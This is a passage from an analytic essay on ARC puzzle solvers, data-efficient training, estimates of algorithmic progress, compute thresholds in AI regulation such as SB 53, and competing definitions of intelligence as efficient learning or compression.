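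The last column uses the ratio from the Slowrun example. In the top row, even such a compute-heavy method brings the forecast forward by more than 70 years. In the bottom row, text is plentiful, so a developer would ignore the method and the forecast wouldn't change.

The 78-year figure is not a realistic forecast, because developers also generate synthetic data and use reinforcement learning, which doesn't require more web text. How far synthetic data can replace new text is uncertain. Patel and Han have no particular reason to think it will fail, but they didn't test it. The better it works, the closer the real situation is to the bottom row, and the less difference a Slowrun-type gain would make.

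Success on ARC alone gives forecasters little reason to change their predicted dates. It shows that some puzzles can be solved without large-scale pretraining, but a forecast depends on whether a method saves data or computation on the tasks relevant to that forecast.

### The pace of algorithmic progress

Most forecasts already assume that training methods will keep improving. Forecasters usually call this algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as using less training computation to reach a given level of ability, through better algorithms or data.

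Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated its speed. They combined results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score C for each model, then related it to training computation F by

C = k log F + b.

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. Within families of Llama models that share a training recipe, k averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

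The leading models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year in total, so better methods would account for a little over half of the growth. But k differed a lot between the Llama families, and estimates of the yearly factor range from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also assume that progress is equally fast at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

At the central rate of sixfold yearly progress, a method that cut computation tenfold would be worth about 15 months of normal progress. A forecaster who already assumes that rate would double-count if they added the whole gain, because some of the assumed progress will come from inventions of this kind. Slowrun's method wouldn't count as algorithmic progress under this definition, because it uses more computation.

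Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithmic progress an even larger role. He thinks it has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). His view is compatible with Ho and colleagues' range, though he can see Anthropic's internal data.

Algorithmic improvements in this sense often come from better data. Patel and Han trained small models on every pairing of one year's training recipe with one year's text collection from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Developers improved the data by collecting more of the web and filtering it more cleverly, which is different from making a model learn more from each sentence.

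These gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year. That is well below Ho and colleagues' central estimate, but Patel and Han studied only pretraining, with public methods and very small runs. They also note that careful filtering may matter less for large models, and that much of the value of new model designs comes from making very large runs possible.

Lower pretraining loss doesn't reliably mean greater ability either. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it doesn't measure what a model later learns from reinforcement learning. For example, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3.

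Pretraining loss and capability can also improve at different rates. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Improvement in capability scores did not speed up nearly as much, according to Radar Digital. Since Slowrun measures only loss, its tenfold gain could mean a smaller gain in what finished models can do.

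### Small developers, large laboratories and compute thresholds

Efficient methods could help small developers catch up, much as mdlARC and TRM let individual researchers do well on ARC. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after.

Large laboratories can use the same methods, however, and may gain more from them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, writes that many innovations bring little or no benefit in small training runs and a growing benefit as runs get larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which the transformer, for example, was about six times as efficient as the older LSTM network at 10^15 operations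 and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. If two laboratories with these budgets both switched from LSTMs to transformers, the larger one's advantage would grow from 100-fold to about 470-fold, measured in the computation an LSTM would need.

For the data-efficient methods tested so far, the second outcome seems more likely at the frontier. Ensembles and repeated passes need less text, which anyone can download, but more computing power, which large laboratories have in abundance. Small developers can still reach last year's abilities more cheaply. The most capable ARC systems from small teams also started from models pretrained by large companies, so those teams depend on companies continuing to release their weights.

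Both outcomes are a problem for laws that use training computation to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below it. According to 机器之心, he also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. Large developers can therefore fall below the threshold even if no small group makes a breakthrough.

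Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations since June. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, the lower threshold would offset only about 15 months of algorithmic progress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that it could burden smaller developers and so favor well-funded laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about one hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models. Kaplan's disclosure weakens that comparison, at least for Claude, but not the concern about costs.

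A method like Slowrun's increases computation, so it would push a model over a regulatory compute threshold sooner. Only methods that save computation let a capable model stay below the threshold. TRM's training took at most about 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the current threshold, but TRM doesn't need regulation because it can only fill in grids.

Computing power still matters even when a single training run uses little of it. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since laboratories also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A compute threshold for a single training run misses much of that use. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including general capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and the extent to which AI carries out AI research, with independent evaluators working inside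 the laboratories. Such tests could identify a dangerous model however little data or computation it took, but only if someone knows the model exists. A compute threshold is cruder, but a developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross it.

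## What solving puzzles with little data shows about intelligence

Chollet built ARC on a definition of intelligence as efficient learning, which might favor a network that solves puzzles with little data. Whether such a network rates higher than a language model depends on how we count what each system knew beforehand and whether we include tasks other than grid puzzles. For both kinds of system, a correct grid is also weaker evidence of understanding than it seems.

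### Intelligence as efficient learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. Skill alone doesn't count, because developers can buy it with enough hand-written rules or enough training data. Leaving out an average over possible training sequences, the formula is

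intelligence = average over tasks of (value × skill × difficulty) / (built-in knowledge + experience).

Value is how much we care about a task. Chollet expresses difficulty, knowledge and experience relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. If that program takes 100 bits and starting from the untrained system would save 30 of them, the system's built-in knowledge is 0.3. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. Difficulty is the share of the program that would still be missing given both the untrained system and the shortest program that fits the training examples. If a system starts out with the answer, the difficulty is zero, so the system gets no credit for solving the task.

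Suppose a small solver gets 40 of 100 grid puzzles right and a language model gets 90. Every puzzle has a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.2, and skill is 1 if the system solves the puzzle and 0 if it doesn't. The small solver has built-in knowledge of 0.3 and gets 0.5 from the demonstrations, so it scores 0.2 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.25 on each puzzle it solves and averages 0.10 over all 100. The language model has 0.6 from pretraining and needs only 0.2 from the demonstrations. It also scores 0.25 per solved puzzle, but it averages 0.225 because it solves more puzzles.

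This calculation treats pretraining as built-in knowledge, so each relevant bit counts once. If we instead start from the model's random weights and treat pretraining as experience, Chollet's formula counts the same information again each time a slow learner receives it without absorbing it. If the model needed ten exposures to everything, its experience would be 6.2 and its average would fall to 0.029. The ranking flips again if we add 900 other tasks, such as writing and programming, that the model does equally well and the small solver can't do at all.

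| What we count | Small solver | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles, pretraining as built-in knowledge | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| Grid puzzles, pretraining as experience with ten exposures | 0.10 | 0.029 |
| Grid puzzles and 900 other tasks, pretraining as experience | 0.010 | 0.029 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ones, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. But the formula does help with the common objection that language models train on so much text, because it counts only information relevant to the task. Knowing the dates of treaties barely counts against a model when it solves a grid puzzle. The formula also ignores computing power, which Chollet mentions only as a possible addition, so TRM's three days on four processors don't count against it.

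To compare systems in practice, Chollet recommends choosing ones with similar built-in knowledge and the same range of tasks, then measuring which needs the least experience to reach a fixed level of skill. ARC's leaderboards rank systems by score and cost, so by this standard they don't compare intelligence. Chollet also wanted a test for which nobody could generate new training data at will. ARC-AGI-1 stopped meeting that condition, at least for its training puzzles, when Hodel wrote Re-ARC, which generates new examples of them.

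Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. That seems right. A person who learned slowly but eventually understood all of physics would still strike most people as intelligent.

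### Intelligence as compression

Liao and Gu's claim for CompressARC, that compression alone can produce intelligent behaviour, belongs to an older tradition. Liao and Gu trace it to work by Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado in 1998 and later by Mahoney, Hutter and Legg. The best-known definition from this tradition is in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which rates an agent by how well it achieves goals across all environments that a computer could simulate:

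Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.

Intelligence involves compression because an agent has to predict what its actions will lead to. Good prediction and good compression are the same ability, since data that was predicted to be likely can be encoded in few bits. The ideal agent would consider every program that fits its observations so far and give more weight to the shorter ones. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) explains that the measure can only be computed in the limit, so turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

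The preference for short programs is controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on making good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses should be preferred. Chollet also objects, using an example with points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above 0", but it fails if the next point is −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the answer of the nearer one gets this point right.

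The example shows that the shortest rule can be wrong, but one failure doesn't make it a bad bet. If the right answer for −0.1 had been "false", the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong. How often short rules are right depends on where the problems come from. They are a very good bet for ARC puzzles, because people designed those puzzles so that other people could find the rule from about three examples.

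CompressARC therefore supports a modest version of the compression view. A network trained to describe a puzzle briefly can find rules that nobody gave it. But Legg and Hutter's theory concerns an agent that does well in every kind of environment, and CompressARC's designers chose its network for one kind of puzzle. VARC also did better on single puzzles without any compression loss, so compression isn't the only way to get such results. Case and Danger include a section called "Compression Is Not All You Need" in their paper, although they admire the principle and put it in their title.

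One could test the theory more directly by giving the same network two completed versions of each puzzle, one with the correct answer and one with a plausible wrong answer, and measuring which it can describe in fewer bits. If the correct version usually took fewer bits, even in networks with quite different designs, that would suggest that compression explains more of their success.

### Evolution and childhood as pretraining

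People seem to be the best low-data learners because they usually need no practice to solve an ARC puzzle from three examples, but they draw on much more than those examples. Unlike a network that starts with random weights, an adult has inherited a visual system that picks out objects and has spent years looking at things and moving them around.

Several researchers compare evolution to pretraining. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) says evolution compresses generations of trial and error into the genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) likens the brain's wiring at birth to the weights of an artificial network and describes the genome as a compressed record of what ancestors experienced.

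One reply is that the genome is too small to hold much. It has about 3.2 billion base pairs, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024). At two bits each, that is 800 megabytes for the entire body, a tenth of the size of NVARC's 4 billion weights at 16 bits each. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, the brain's wiring appears to be at least a million times as complex as the genome. So evolution can't have stored anything like a library of text in the genome, and most of the wiring must come from general growth rules and experience.

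This reply is weaker than it seems for ARC, though. The puzzles assume only core knowledge, such as what an object is, and designers fitted much of it into CompressARC's code, which is tiny compared with 800 megabytes. Chollet calls evolution an "extremely low-bandwidth" channel that can record only what stays the same over very long periods. Basic facts about objects and space do stay the same, and he based ARC on them. A small genome could therefore still give people most of the built-in knowledge that the puzzles require. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* supports this idea with an experiment in which a small network generated the weights of a larger one. The resulting solutions performed as well as directly trained ones and were far more compressible.

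Childhood experience is harder to assess. A common rough estimate is that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, about as much text as NanoGPT Slowrun allows and about a hundredth of GPT-2's training text. This is a good reason to think people learn language more efficiently than language models. But ARC contains no language, and children see far more than they hear. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has spent about 17,500 hours seeing by the age of four, mostly while moving around and handling things. If childhood prepares people for ARC, this visual experience is probably the relevant part, and pretraining on video is a closer comparison than pretraining on text.

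Chollet has given different accounts of where the core knowledge comes from. In 2019 he wrote that evolution had encoded it in human DNA, but in their report on the 2025 competition, he and his colleagues write that children acquire it, typically before the age of four. If children do learn it, they do so from thousands of hours of experience, which strengthens the comparison with pretraining. But experience can't explain everything, since even very young children are good at learning abstract rules from a few examples, as Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev point out (*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, 2023).

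We should count prior data the same way for people and machines. If we count every page that a language model read, we should also count all the lives and deaths that shaped the human genome. Both figures become much smaller if we count only the useful information that a person or model still has when starting a puzzle.

Chollet would subtract inherited knowledge about objects and numbers before measuring intelligence, but not inherited ways of learning, which he considers part of intelligence. A language model may have picked up both from its pretraining. The concept of symmetry would count as knowledge, while the habit of testing a guess against every example looks more like a way of learning. Chollet admits that the boundary between the two is fluid, and how much intelligence the model gets credit for depends on where that boundary is drawn.

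### Right grids, wrong rules

ARC scores can mislead if a system gets the right grid for the wrong reason. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, whose puzzles illustrate 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". They gave 480 test items to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for the output grid and the rule in plain English. They judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the demonstrations, or wrong.

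In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. Colour numbers are only arbitrary labels, but the rule happened to fit the demonstrations. It gave the wrong test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude and Gemini both got it right with a rule about the rarest numbers in the grid.

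| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

The difference between o3 and people is probably real but may be smaller than it looks. About 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids were missing or too unclear to judge. If all of those had been unintended, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. The models also received the grids as digits, while people saw coloured pictures and so couldn't be misled by colour numbers. The models could run Python code and are now well over a year old.

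When the puzzles were shown as pictures instead of digits, the models had the opposite problem. Only 29.2% of o3's grids were correct, but 40.0% of its rules were the intended ones. It often found the right rule but failed to produce the right grid, so grid scores can understate as well as overstate how well a model infers the rules.

Small networks can't state a rule in English, but researchers can test whether they apply it reliably. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three demonstration pairs and ten test inputs instead of the usual one to three. The best pretrained model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.5% of the test inputs correctly but got all ten right on only 23% of the puzzles. Of the small networks, VARC answered 17.6% of the inputs correctly and got all ten right on 2% of the puzzles, while TRM answered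 7.4% correctly and got all ten right on 0.1%. Both were trained from scratch on the new puzzles, without the augmentation and voting that normally help them a lot.

Qwen got all ten inputs right on 23% of the puzzles. That share would be about 63% if it solved each puzzle for either all inputs or none, and about 1% if each answer were right or wrong independently of the others. This suggests that Qwen often finds a rule that works for some inputs and fails for others.

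VARC did much better with 24 demonstration pairs per puzzle than with three. With 24, it answered 77.4% of the inputs correctly and fully solved 58.3% of the puzzles, more than any of the language models, which had only three pairs. VARC can evidently learn these rules, but three examples are often too few. On Chollet's definition of intelligence that is a serious weakness, because a system that needs eight times as many examples learns inefficiently.

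VARC also shows internal signs of abstraction. Mondorf and colleagues compared the lists of numbers VARC had learned for different puzzles. In 86% of comparisons, two puzzles that called for the same action, such as moving or recolouring an object, had more similar lists than two that called for different actions. Chance would give 50%. VARC's training didn't include information about which puzzles shared an action. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't prove VARC uses this similarity when it answers.

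### Using and keeping a rule

Someone who has understood a rule can usually do more with it than produce one grid. The five tests in *PotARCin* check whether models can too, for example by having them write the rule as a program or work backwards from an output to a possible input. Five leading models, mostly at low reasoning effort, produced 63% to 89% of the correct grids for ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles but passed all five tests on 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new handmade puzzles, they produced 17% to 64% of the correct grids and passed all five tests on 1% to 8% of the puzzles.

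The paper's models could usually use a rule once they could write it as code, though less reliably than one would expect of a person who could do the same. By the published counts for the older puzzles, a model with a correct program misjudged about 7% of the examples, failed to invent a valid one 16% of the time, and failed to work backwards 10% of the time. The paper claims that models "frequently contradict" rules they have correctly written down, and reports that programs and answers agreed only 21% of the time on the older puzzles. That figure is weak evidence for the claim because it covers only cases where the program was correct and the answer to another test was wrong, and these can hardly agree.

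*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests whether a system keeps what it has learned and gets better at learning. The learner works through 200 test inputs from 25 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which return after gaps with new inputs. It sees no demonstrations at first. It loses one point for each demonstration it requests and each wrong answer, up to eight of each, and loses the full 16 if it fails. This is close to a format Chollet suggested in 2019, which would score solvers by how much feedback they need. Lenton and colleagues then freeze the learner and test it on new inputs for the same puzzles and on 100 puzzles it has never seen. The table shows how many fewer points the language model Qwen3.5-9B lost than a copy whose memory they wiped before every input.

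| What Qwen3.5-9B could keep | Saved on familiar puzzles | Saved on unseen puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | about 0% | about 0% |
| A program for each puzzle | 65% | 3% |
| Changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

Notes worked much better on familiar puzzles when Lenton and colleagues told a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, exactly what to record. It then saved 74% on those puzzles but only 7% on unseen ones, which is within the margin of error. Only changing the weights clearly helped with new puzzles. This fits the view that adapting weights can teach a system something that written notes don't. But Qwen trained by imitating GLM, so it received knowledge from a stronger model, and part of what it learned was how to use the software around it. It also isn't obvious that people would improve on unseen puzzles. Chollet didn't expect practice on ARC's training puzzles to raise human scores.

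### The designers' share

A sceptic can say that a solver built for one benchmark displays the intelligence of the people who built it. Chollet argued that when an engineer studies a question from an IQ test and writes a program to solve it, "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". CompressARC's tables for direction, mdlARC's coordinates and AlexNot's pattern-matchers all came from people who had studied ARC puzzles and worked out what a solver would need.

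The best reply uses another of Chollet's ideas, developer-aware generalisation, which means handling a situation that is new to both the system and its developers. Icecuber could write an operation that mirrors a grid, but could not write the rule of a hidden puzzle. When a solver finds that rule, its designers have supplied the means to express it, but the solver has worked it out. VARC and TRM also solved some of Mondorf and colleagues' puzzles, which didn't exist when the two systems were built. Their success was modest, though, and the new puzzles use concepts from ConceptARC, which was already public.

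This reply is stronger for some systems than for others. CHARM relied on generators for a thousand known rules, so when a hidden puzzle resembles one of those rules, more of the solution may come from people. AlexNot's compression and search also work on differential equations, which suggests that its method is more than a collection of ARC tricks, although people had to supply new building blocks for the equations.

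The objection also applies to language models, which learned from text by millions of people who had already done much of the thinking, and to humans, who owe their grasp of objects to evolution. In each case, the solver's own achievement is the part of the answer that it did not start with. For a hidden ARC puzzle, that part is small but real, and it is larger for a network whose designers gave it a few symmetries than for one that trained on a thousand handwritten rules.
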